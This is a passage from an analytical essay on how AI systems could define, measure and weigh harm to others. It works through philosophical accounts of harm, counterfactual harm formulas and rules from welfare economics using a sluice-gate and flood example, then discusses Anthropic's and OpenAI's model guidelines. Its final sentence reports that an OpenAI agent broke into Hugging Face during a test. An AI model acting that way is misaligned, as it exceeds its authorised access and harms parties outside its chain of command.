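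The account has trouble with harms that would have happened anyway. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack didn't harm him.

The same thing can happen at the gate if the system floods the valley one step before a storm would have, and drowns a deer that can't swim. Without the system, the deer would have had one more step of grazing, worth 1. On this account, the harm is 1, although life in the dry valley was worth 10.

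The philosopher Erik Carlson describes a case in which the account is a very bad guide to action. Batman can press one of four buttons. The first would leave him very well off, the second slightly less so, the third very badly off and the fourth even worse. If he hadn't pressed the second, he would have pressed the first, and if he hadn't pressed the third, he would have pressed the fourth. So on this account, pressing the second button harms him but pressing the third doesn't. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, point out that this gives him no reason to press the third. An AI system judged this way could seem harmless because it would otherwise have done something worse.

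The account also implies that some failures to help are harms. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs, then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account Batman's decision harmed him. Some philosophers accept this implication and others find it absurd. It looks worse in the fish's case. A flood would raise the fish's prospects by 4.5, so if the system is about to open the gate and then decides against it, the account implies that the decision harms the fish.

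### Bad states and negative influence

The main rival is the causal account, according to which an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state. This handles the heart attack, provided that being dead counts as a bad state, because the heart attack caused Batman's death whatever the cannonball would have done. But philosophers have read "bad state" in several ways, and each has a troublesome case:

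| What makes a state bad | Troublesome case |
|---|---|
| It is bad in itself, like pain | Someone kills a person painlessly |
| It falls below an acceptable level | A billionaire loses $1,000 |
| It is worse than the person's earlier state | A mother drugs her sick son so that he stops recovering, which leaves him as ill as he was |
| The person would have been better off not being in it | A fan cures Batman with a pill, but a fan at the back of the queue had one that also tasted of strawberries |

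Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, uses the case of a billionaire who loses money to argue that a person can suffer harm without ever being badly off. Seana Shiffrin, who proposed the case, thinks the loss does the billionaire no harm. If somebody had stolen the money, the theft would also wrong her, but Rabenberg doesn't think it would change whether she had suffered harm. In another of his cases, a magician replaces someone's torn-off arm with a new one that hurts when she raises it. The magician has caused a new and rather bad state, having a mediocre arm, but hasn't harmed her.

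The sick boy is a problem only for the third reading. His attainable utility before the drug already included his recovery, so the impact formula correctly gives a loss. The strawberry pill is a less convincing objection. It depends on the claim that if Batman had not ended up at exactly his present level of health, it would have been because he got the nicer pill. Johansson and Risberg consider and reject the reply that his cure would have failed instead, but their claim still seems a weak basis for discarding a theory.

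They propose that to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being, and they call this the Negative Influence on Well-Being Account. A stock market crash can be bad for the economy even if another crash would have come the next day. Likewise, the heart attack can be bad for Batman. The fan's pill has a good effect on him, so it doesn't harm him. When it is unclear whether an act harms someone, as with the golf clubs, it seems equally unclear whether it adversely affects them.

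An obvious objection is that this analysis tells us almost nothing. Johansson and Risberg reply that an analysis isn't wrong just because its two sides mean the same thing. They concede that theirs is less informative than its two rivals, but argue that it is informative enough to rule both out. They also suspect that no single relation explains every adverse effect, and that some are causal while others depend on what would have happened otherwise.

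This account may be the right answer to the philosophical question, but it is of little use to a designer. A system controlling the sluice gate would have to calculate whether opening the gate adversely affects the deer, and the account leaves that to judgement. It agrees with our intuitions in hard cases partly because we have to use those intuitions to apply it.

Bradley concluded from the failures of earlier theories that ethics should stop using the concept of harm. Lawmakers are unlikely to stop using it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

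### A formula for expected harm

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. They start from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each one depends on its direct causes and on unobserved factors. By changing the action while holding the unobserved factors fixed, one can work out what would have happened to the same person.

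They then choose a default action for the comparison, which avoids Carlson's problem. What the system would otherwise have done no longer matters. The harm of action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is:

harm = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max( 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) )

Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome it might have had, and U is the person's utility. P is the probability of y* under the default, given what actually happened. The sum runs over every y*, and the "max" counts only cases where the default would have been better. The expected harm before acting is the average of this sum over the action's possible outcomes.

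Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, who have an unforeseeable allergy to it. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if the allergy is independent of whether they would have recovered without treatment.

| Patients out of 100 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
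| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. For a patient who died after treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, since half of such patients would have lived without treatment.

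Measuring impact as the change in average prospects doesn't distinguish the treatments either, because each raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that this change always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm if it comes with as much extra benefit.

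To make a system averse to harm, they subtract λ times the harm from its utility. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The size of λ can matter a great deal, as another of their examples shows. Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that is averse only to variable returns never makes the $10 trade, and may cancel the investment.

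The harm-averse assistant makes the trade only if λ is above about 12. When λ is 10, which sounds cautious, it still multiplies the stake by 20.

### Why scoring outcomes isn't enough

Richens and colleagues prove that designers can't prevent needless harm in every environment just by giving the system feedback on outcomes, for instance by marking deaths after treatment 2 as especially bad. An action is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as good on average and do less expected harm. The theorem covers factual objectives, whose scores depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For any such objective, there is some change in the environment after which a system that maximises it will take needlessly harmful actions, even if the system is retrained in the new environment. The theorem assumes that the person cares to some degree about outcomes, and not just about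 which action the system takes.

The proof relies on pairs of environments that produce the same statistics. For example, two hospitals might each have two drugs that save 80 patients in 100. In the first hospital, drug A works like treatment 1 and drug B like treatment 2, while in the second it is the other way round. Each drug has the same survival record in both hospitals, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both. Whichever drug it favours, it is wrong in the hospital where that drug works like treatment 2.

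Richens and colleagues correctly write that systems with factual objectives "are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes, but the theorem doesn't show that such changes are common. The proof also restricts which actions the system can choose from. If the default is always available, an objective that rewards only taking the default, such as a doctor's objective of never treating anyone, never counts as harmful, because an action does no harm compared with itself.

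A harm-averse system also couldn't use survival records to tell the two hospitals apart. The records only narrow the harm to a range of 0 to 20 patients in 100 for either drug, as with the perceived harm that Bellot and colleagues studied. The system's objective avoids needless harm under the researchers' assumption that the system knows the causal model.

### Choosing the dose of a drug

Richens and colleagues applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used an existing model, based on data from randomised trials, that predicts how much patients' symptoms improve at each daily dose. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was no drug.

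The dose with the best average result was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a dose with 0.2% less average improvement halved the expected harm, and one with 2% less reduced it by 90%.

But the harm was tiny to begin with. Putting the published parameters into the researchers' formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Roughly one patient in 240 would do worse than without the drug. This is why it takes such a large λ to lower the dose by 2 mg. These figures exclude side effects because utility covers only symptoms. The model also assumes that random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at any dose.

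An objective that penalizes variable outcomes would also choose lower doses here, without using counterfactuals. But Richens and colleagues show that if outcomes varied greatly among untreated patients and the drug made them more alike, this objective would select a dose that did more harm and less good than the dose with the best average outcome.

### The golf clubs and the second thief

Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default action. If the default is that Batman keeps them, keeping them does no harm. If he were a clerk in a golf shop and Robin had already paid, the natural default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin. Richens and colleagues think people usually have some default in mind when they talk about harm, and that the formula should leave the choice of default open.

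The basic formula misses harm that would have happened anyway. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, Bob loses them with or without Alice. For such cases, the researchers measure harm along chosen causal paths. They ignore Alice's effect on Eve by assuming that Eve would still have stolen nothing if Alice hadn't robbed Bob. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him by their full value.

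The same causal model can fit two cases that we judge differently. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots him from a distance to spare him the torture. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first case but not in the second. Richens and colleagues get both answers by counting only the direct causal path from Alice's action to Bob's outcome for the theft, and every path for the shooting. They conclude that there are two kinds of harm and that people must specify which they mean. This is reasonable, but the equations don't determine which kind matters in a new case, so someone would have to tell an AI system.

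### A causal definition with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues object to this freedom to choose paths. Their definition includes a general account of causation, and instead of a default action it has a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harmful. Utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

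- Her actual outcome is worse than the default utility.
- There is an alternative event such that the actual event, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The words "rather than" make the definition contrastive. To test for causation, we replace the event with the alternative, sometimes holding other facts as they actually were, and check whether the better outcome follows. Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have left her worse off without holding any of those facts fixed.

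To test whether the heart attack harmed Batman, we keep fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, since he was already dead when it hit him. If we remove the heart attack with that fact still fixed, he lives. The heart attack therefore harmed him, taking being alive as the default. The path method of Richens and colleagues gives the same answer, but Beckers and colleagues aren't sure whether the two methods always agree.

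In the golf clubs example, the default is Robin's utility without the clubs. He ends up no worse off than that, so Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, a higher default would be plausible, and by that default Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

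Their example for AI is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that Bob, the driver, needs 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the car steers into the safety fence instead. This injures Bob, but less severely than a collision would have. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car harmed him, but it didn't strictly harm him if its only alternative was to do nothing. Bob says he would have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option and he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

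The range of options also matters for the two treatments. Suppose the doctor can give either treatment or neither, and the default utility is survival. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment 1, 16 would have lived with treatment 2. Of the 20 who die after treatment 2, 16 would have lived with treatment 1. On this definition each treatment harms 16 patients, so the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture disappears. If no treatment is the only alternative, the numbers of patients harmed are again 0 and 10.

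Each team has counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergy. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that no treatment is the better default for judging the drug's effect.

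They in turn describe a thief who takes money from Bob, after which a kind colleague gives him the same amount. If Bob's original wealth sets the default utility, he doesn't end up below it, so the theft didn't harm him. They also imagine an officer who doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier. A sniper shoots the soldier, and a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. If we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank. That seems wrong, since no rescue could have succeeded.

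### What the designer has to choose

All these definitions leave room for a person's goals, capabilities, position and knowledge, although they do so in different places:

| Definition | Goals | Capabilities and position | Knowledge | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | How good each outcome is for her | What happens to her with and without the event | How she acts in each case | What would have happened instead |
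| Causal | Which states are bad for her, on some readings | Which states the event causes in her | How she responds to the event | What makes a state bad |
| Negative influence | What her well-being consists of, on some theories | How the event affects her | How she responds to the event | When an effect is adverse |
| Richens and colleagues | The utility function | The circumstances x and the equations | The equations for what she does | Causal model, utility, default action, paths and λ |
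| Beckers and colleagues | The utility function | The equations and the actual facts | The equations for what she does | Variables, range of options, utility and default utility |

Knowledge is the easiest of the four to leave out, because a model can run without it. Bob complained that the car never gave him the information, and a model without an alert can't represent that complaint.

Suppose a system will flood the valley one step from now and can sound a siren first. For a deer that can't swim, the future is worth 10 if the valley stays dry, 1 if it floods without a siren, and 6.4 if it floods after a siren. If the default is a dry valley, the harm to the deer is 9 without the siren and 3.6 with it. If the default is a flood without a siren, sounding the siren does no harm and benefits the deer by 5.4. Whether the system has harmed a deer it warned therefore depends on which default the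 designer chose.

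## Weighing one agent's gain against another's loss

Even after a designer has chosen a default, the flood leaves two numbers with opposite signs. Compared with a dry valley, the fish in the river gains 4.5 and the deer that can swim loses 4.6. A neutral way of combining them would be convenient, but "neutral" can mean three different things:

- Neutral about goals: the measure doesn't assume that anyone has any particular goal.
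- Neutral between agents: it doesn't matter who gains and who loses. If the deer gained 4.5 and the fish lost 4.6, the verdict would be the same.
- Neutral about direction: a gain counts for as much as a loss of the same size.

Most of the measures discussed so far are neutral in some of these senses and not in others.

| Measure | Goals | Agents | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation with random auxiliary goals | Yes | No, only the system's own abilities count | Yes |
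| Relative reachability | Yes | No, only the system's own abilities count | No, only losses count |
| Sum of the changes in everyone's attainable utility | No, it uses the goals each agent has | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of everyone's losses | No, it uses the goals each agent has | Yes | No |
| Sum of everyone's empowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Summed empowerment, which Yang and colleagues used to protect their bystander, is neutral in all three senses, but it can still rate drowning a deer as no worse than leaving it to graze. Suppose the deer can't swim. The flood raises the fish's empowerment from 0 bits to 1 and lowers the deer's from 1 to 0, so the sum is 1 bit with or without the flood.

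### Adding gains and losses

If we use the animals' actual goals and add up the changes, we get 4.5 − 4.6 = −0.1, so the flood is slightly bad. Now suppose we write the fish's rewards as 1 per step in the river and 2 in the flooded valley, instead of 0.5 and 1. The fish makes the same choices, but its gain is now 9 and the sum is +4.4. Multiplying the fish's rewards by anything above 4.6 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.02, turns the flood from bad to good. A second fish in the river would have the same effect on the sum as doubling the first one's rewards, but it would be a real difference in the river rather than a choice about how to write the rewards.

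The scale is arbitrary because utilities represent choices, including choices between gambles. Suppose the fish is indifferent between a step in the river and a coin toss between a step in the flooded valley and a step on dry land. The river's utility must then be halfway between the other two. The numbers 0, 0.5 and 1 satisfy this, as do 0, 1 and 2, or 100, 150 and 200. All three sets predict the same behaviour, so an AI system cannot learn from watching the fish which set to add to the deer's utilities.

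The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction than another, and many economists tried to manage without such comparisons. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow showed how little is possible without them. He considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and required them to work for any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two. The only methods that meet these conditions let one person decide everything. Sen later proved that using utility numbers instead of rankings doesn't help if one person's numbers can't be compared with another's.

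So several writers have proposed a common scale. One proposal sets each agent's worst possible future at 0 and its best at 1. In the invented flood, both animals' futures range from 0 to 10, so the fish gains 0.45 and the deer loses 0.46, however we write the rewards. But this assumes that every agent has the same amount at stake in life. The result also depends on which futures we include. Adding a distant lake worth 20 to the fish would shrink the fish's gain from the flood to 0.225, even if the fish could never reach the lake. If we include only the futures with the gate open and with it shut, every winner gains 1 and every loser loses 1, so adding up the gains and losses amounts to a majority vote.

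Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended using the variance of an agent's utilities instead of the distance between the highest and lowest. This makes a single extreme outcome matter less, but somebody still has to choose which outcomes to include.

Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a creature can notice should count equally for every creature. An animal that notices finer differences would then count for more, which is hard to justify.

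John Harsanyi (1955) imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. The observer has to judge whether it is better to be one person in their circumstances or another in theirs. Harsanyi thought people's basic psychology was similar enough for such judgements to be reasonable. That seems fair for two neighbours, but it's much harder to believe anyone can imagine being a fish with a fish's tastes. Anyone who adopts one of these scales is partly deciding how much each animal should matter. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' caring coefficients at least make that decision explicit.

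### Other ways to combine the numbers

Adding isn't compulsory, and some other rules are less sensitive to the fish's scale:

| Rule | Flood with the original rewards | Flood with the fish's rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Add gains and losses | Forbidden (−0.1) | Permitted (+4.4) |
| Count only losses | Forbidden (4.6 lost) | Forbidden (4.6 lost) |
| Protect the worst-off | Permitted (lowest rises from 5 to 5.4) | Forbidden (lowest falls from 10 to 5.4) |
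| Forbid any loss | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If only losses count, no gain to the fish, however large, can justify the deer's loss. Under this rule, the answer is the same in both columns only because the fish loses nothing. If every option caused someone a loss, we would have to compare losses and would again need a common scale.

Counting only losses also favours whoever already has the valley. Suppose the valley has been under water for years, with a fish in it and a deer on the hill. Draining it would send the fish back to the river, a loss of 5, and give the deer a gain of 3.6. The rule forbids draining the valley, just as it forbade flooding it. A designer could soften the rule by, for example, counting a loss as twice a gain of the same size. The rule would then allow a flood only if the fish gained more than 9.2.

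Protecting the worst-off, also one of the options for the considerate robot, favours the flood with the original rewards. It would still favour the flood if the deer ended up with 5.01, so this rule can favour a tiny rise in the lowest figure despite an enormous loss to another agent.

This rule compares levels, so it needs even more information than the sum does. Adding a constant to all the fish's rewards doesn't change its gain, but it can raise its level above the deer's and so change which animal the rule protects.

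Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. A rule that allows only such changes has the great advantage of requiring no comparisons between agents. But almost every action that affects many people makes somebody slightly worse off, so a system that followed this rule strictly would hardly ever act. If an action affects a thousand people, and each independently has a 1% chance of losing by it, the chance that nobody loses is about 1 in 23,000.

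### No loss for any goal

Turner has applied the idea of forbidding losses to goals instead of agents. He calls an AI system non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if, for every goal P in S,

V(P, system on) ≥ V(P, system off)

Here V is how much of P a person could expect to achieve if she pursued it with her actual skill. The idea is that designers don't know exactly what people want, and people often don't either, so the system should leave people able to pursue any goal in a broad set. In one of Turner's examples, you ask an AI system to help you choose shoes. If you would end up with blue shoes whatever you had wanted beforehand, the system has probably manipulated you, and it has obstructed most of your possible preferences about shoes. A system that gave you a lot of money and then shut itself off would obstruct hardly any.

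If we measure a person's power as an average over the goals in S, a system that meets the condition can't reduce that power, because none of the figures in the average goes down.

In the flood example, suppose a deer that can swim has one of two goals, either to be in the dry valley or to be on the hill. Opening the gate lowers the deer's attainable utility for the valley goal from 10 to 0 and leaves it at 9 for the hill goal. The system is therefore obstructive if and only if S includes the valley goal. Designers have to leave some goals out of S, because every AI system obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI system.

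Turner states the condition for one person and one system, and extending it to two animals doesn't resolve the conflict between them. If the gate would be shut without the system, opening it obstructs the deer. If the gate would be open, closing it lowers the fish's attainable utility from 9.5 to 5. A system that may not obstruct either animal has to leave the gate as it would have been without the system.

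Even for one person, forbidding every loss can be too strict. Suppose two goals look the same to you, and you are pursuing both with a plan that suits only the first. The system knows another plan that would work 99% as well for the first goal and far better for the second. If it told you, you might switch and lose 1% on the first goal, so the strict condition would forbid telling you. Turner accepted that a small margin would handle the likely cases, such as requiring that people keep at least 98% of what they could otherwise attain. He also regards non-obstruction as a way to understand why people would want a system they can correct, and doesn't propose it as a rule for the system.

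### Could the winners pay the losers?

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a way to approve changes that hurt some people without comparing one person's utility with another's. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to actually pay.

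Kaldor's and Hicks's tests depend on whether one side could compensate the other, which a fish and a deer can't do, so this example uses people. Suppose a yacht owner would pay $1,000 to have the sluice gate opened. The flood would ruin a farmer's crop, and it would take $6,000 to compensate him, but he has only $500. The flood fails Kaldor's test because $1,000 doesn't cover $6,000, but it passes Hicks's test because the farmer can't raise $1,000 to stop it. If the owner were richer and would pay $10,000, the flood would pass both tests, but the farmer would still be ruined unless someone compensated him.

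If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody loses, and a rule that forbids losses would already allow the change. The tests therefore matter only when the winners don't compensate the losers, which is when the tests are hardest to defend. Because they measure gains and losses in money, the tests also give more weight to people who have more of it.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that Kaldor's test has a logical problem, because a change and its reversal can both pass it. Suppose a flood destroys Bob's grain field and fills Ann's pond with fish. Ann values a sack of grain at 2 and a crate of fish at 1, while Bob values the grain at 1 and the fish at 2.

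| Situation | Ann has | Bob has | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry valley | 3 grain | 3 grain, 3 fish | 6 | 9 |
| Flooded valley | 3 grain, 3 fish | 3 fish | 9 | 6 |
| Flooded valley, and Ann gives Bob 2 fish | 3 grain, 1 fish | 5 fish | 7 | 10 |
| Dry valley, and Bob gives Ann 2 grain | 5 grain | 1 grain, 3 fish | 10 | 7 |

Flooding the valley passes Kaldor's test because Ann could then give Bob two crates of fish, leaving both better off than in the dry valley. But once the valley is flooded, draining it also passes, because Bob could then give Ann two sacks of grain, leaving both better off than in the flood. An AI system that followed the test could open and close the gate repeatedly and count every change as an improvement. Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a change only if the reverse change fails the test, so neither state of this valley would count as better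 than the other.

### Adding up harms

Richens and colleagues' formula measures harm to one person. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2023), put a number on their own rival definition and then combined the numbers for several people. When an act causes somebody's outcome, the harm is:

harm = max( 0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative outcome) − actual utility )

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest result. In their example, a waiter can expect a tip of $20 on a $100 bill, but Alice has only $5 in cash. If utility is the tip divided by 100, she does no harm by giving him $5, because she couldn't have given more. If she gives him $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

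They count 16% of patients as harmed by treatment 1 and 20% as harmed by treatment 2, though the two treatments save equally many. The extra 4% would have died whichever option the doctor chose, and presumably count for the same reason Batman's heart attack does.

The obvious way to measure harm to a whole society is to add up the harm to each person. Beckers and colleagues point out that this treats a harm of 1 to one person as equal to a harm of 1 to anybody else, so the fish's arbitrary scale is a problem here too. They still think adding harms is better than adding utilities, and use a familiar case to show why. Five patients will die without organ transplants, and a healthy man called Billy walks past the hospital. Killing him for his organs would save all five. They argue that if the default is that everybody stays in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, while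 leaving him alone harms nobody.

This depends on what "current state of health" means. If it means that the patients' illnesses take their course, the default for them is death, and leaving Billy alone does no harm. But if it means being ill and alive, with a utility of perhaps 0.3, letting each patient die does 0.3 of harm by the formula. The total for five patients is 1.5, more than the harm of 1 to Billy, so the definition favours killing him. Whether the definition protects Billy therefore depends on the defaults the designer chooses.

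Adding harms also means that enough headaches outweigh a death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compares one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people who each take a one-in-a-million risk of dying. He describes scenarios in which most people would make circular judgments, rating the death worse than the headaches, the headaches worse than the risks, and the risks worse than the death.

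Beckers and colleagues reply that the risk isn't the same in all these scenarios. People treat the risk from driving to a pharmacy as zero and exaggerate the risk from poisonous gas. If we adjust the probabilities to match, there is no circle. This may well explain the judgements, but building it into a machine would be dangerous. In another of their examples, a driverless car that travels at the speed limit has a fatal accident once in a million trips, and one that travels at 80% of the limit has one in two million. Most buyers prefer the faster car, and treating the risks as zero gives the same preference, but it ignores the roughly 500 additional people the faster cars would kill over a billion trips.

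They account for fairness by adding a penalty α to the total if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, so the average is 0.01. If the victims all live in one neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average there is 0.5, and with β at 0.1 the penalty applies. If a lottery picks the victims from the whole population, everyone's expected harm is 0.01, so every group has the same expected average and the penalty does not apply.

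Someone has to list the groups in advance. Beckers and colleagues suggest including every set of five people or fewer, since people dislike policies that sacrifice a few. But then the penalty also applies when the 1,000 victims live all over the country, as long as we know who they are, because the average for any five of them is 1. The penalty is the same size however many groups suffer, so it would no longer favour spreading known harms over concentrating them in one neighbourhood.

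They also define benefit separately from harm, rather than as its opposite, by replacing the default with a range. Only outcomes below the range are harms, and only outcomes above it are benefits. If the fish's range ran from 5 to 6, only 3.5 of its gain of 4.5 would count as a benefit. This fits the way people talk about tips, but the designer has to choose one more number.

### Useful goods and basic capabilities

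John Rawls avoided comparing utilities by comparing what people have. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he lists primary goods, which a rational person would want whatever else she wanted. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least. The principle resembles the rule of protecting the worst-off, but it uses primary goods instead of utility, so nobody has to know how much anyone enjoys her income.

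Turner's power is similar to Rawls's primary goods, since both measure what is useful for most goals. Sen's objection that people differ in what they can do with the same goods applies to Rawls but not to power, which already accounts for each agent's abilities. In 1973, Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz objected that wealth is far more useful to someone who wants to build a business than to someone who wants a simple life among friends, so a measure based on wealth isn't neutral between their goals. Someone also has to decide how much income a given amount of liberty is worth.

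The approach quickly fails for the fish and the deer. Dry land helps a deer get nearly everything it might want but is useless to a fish. Both animals have an interest in food and staying alive, but a list of only those interests can't distinguish the valley from the hill.

Martha Nussbaum starts from what people are able to do and be. She lists ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
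- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with others
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Martha Nussbaum holds that a just society brings everybody up to a threshold on each of the central capabilities, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. She has since extended her capabilities approach to animals, with a list for each species based on its own way of life.

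Thresholds have an advantage over sums. Each animal's threshold depends on the needs of its own species, so doubling the fish's rewards also doubles its threshold and doesn't change whether the fish meets it. Drowning a deer puts it below the threshold for life, and no gain to a fish that already meets its own threshold can make up for that.

The case of the swimming deer is less clear. Suppose a decent life requires 0.5 per step for either animal. The river gives the fish exactly that and the hill gives the deer 0.6, so both have enough with or without the flood, except during the deer's one step in the water. But if a decent life requires 0.7, the fish has too little without the flood, and the deer has too little with it. Nussbaum calls conflicts of this kind tragic because every option wrongs somebody, but even if that is true, the system at the gate still has to choose one.

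The list is also openly not neutral about goals. Someone who cares only about prayer might see no reason to include play. Nussbaum answers that the list protects opportunities that people are free not to use, so a person who fasts still has the capability to be well nourished. Sen has declined to endorse any fixed list. He thinks the people affected should settle it by public discussion, which is sensible for people but doesn't work for deer, since they can't take part.

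### What AI developers tell their models

Companies that deploy AI systems have already had to give some answer. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It asks Claude to weigh the harms and benefits of an action but gives no formula. Claude should consider, among other things, how likely and severe a harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented to the risk. Anthropic also includes the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the things to weigh, so the deer could count.

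The constitution is not neutral between agents, since it has Claude act for its users and for the businesses that build products with it. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate to the other side but not represent their interests. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect other people.

Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for harm it does directly than for harm that someone else freely does with its help. Similarly, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught a lockpicking class that the burglar attended. Anthropic also limits how far Claude should go to prevent harm it hasn't been asked to address. A system that followed these rules would need a much better reason to open the sluice gate than to leave it open if it were already open.

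OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. One aim of an earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), was to prevent "serious harm to users or others". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that its models shouldn't pursue it independently. They follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers work within them, and users direct the model within both. So OpenAI doesn't want a model to add up everyone's gains and losses and act on the total.

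OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The revision also changed the rule on side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the original principle, from September 2025, that models should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones, and disrupt as little as possible. This used to be a root-level rule, which nobody could override in a conversation, but it is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly set aside. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs.

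In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change, although he reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also finds that the explanation of what root-level rules are for now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law, which he thinks is another mistake.

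The change matters for bystanders because the user is often not the one who suffers the side effects. If the yacht owner is the user, he can tell the system to ignore what the water does to the valley. Other rules may still stop the system, including the instruction to minimise harm and the limits that no user can override. But the farmer, who bears the loss, has no place in the chain of command and can't withdraw the permission. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. CNA links the revision to the scrutiny that followed when an OpenAI agent, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, an AI company that was neither the agent's user nor its developer.
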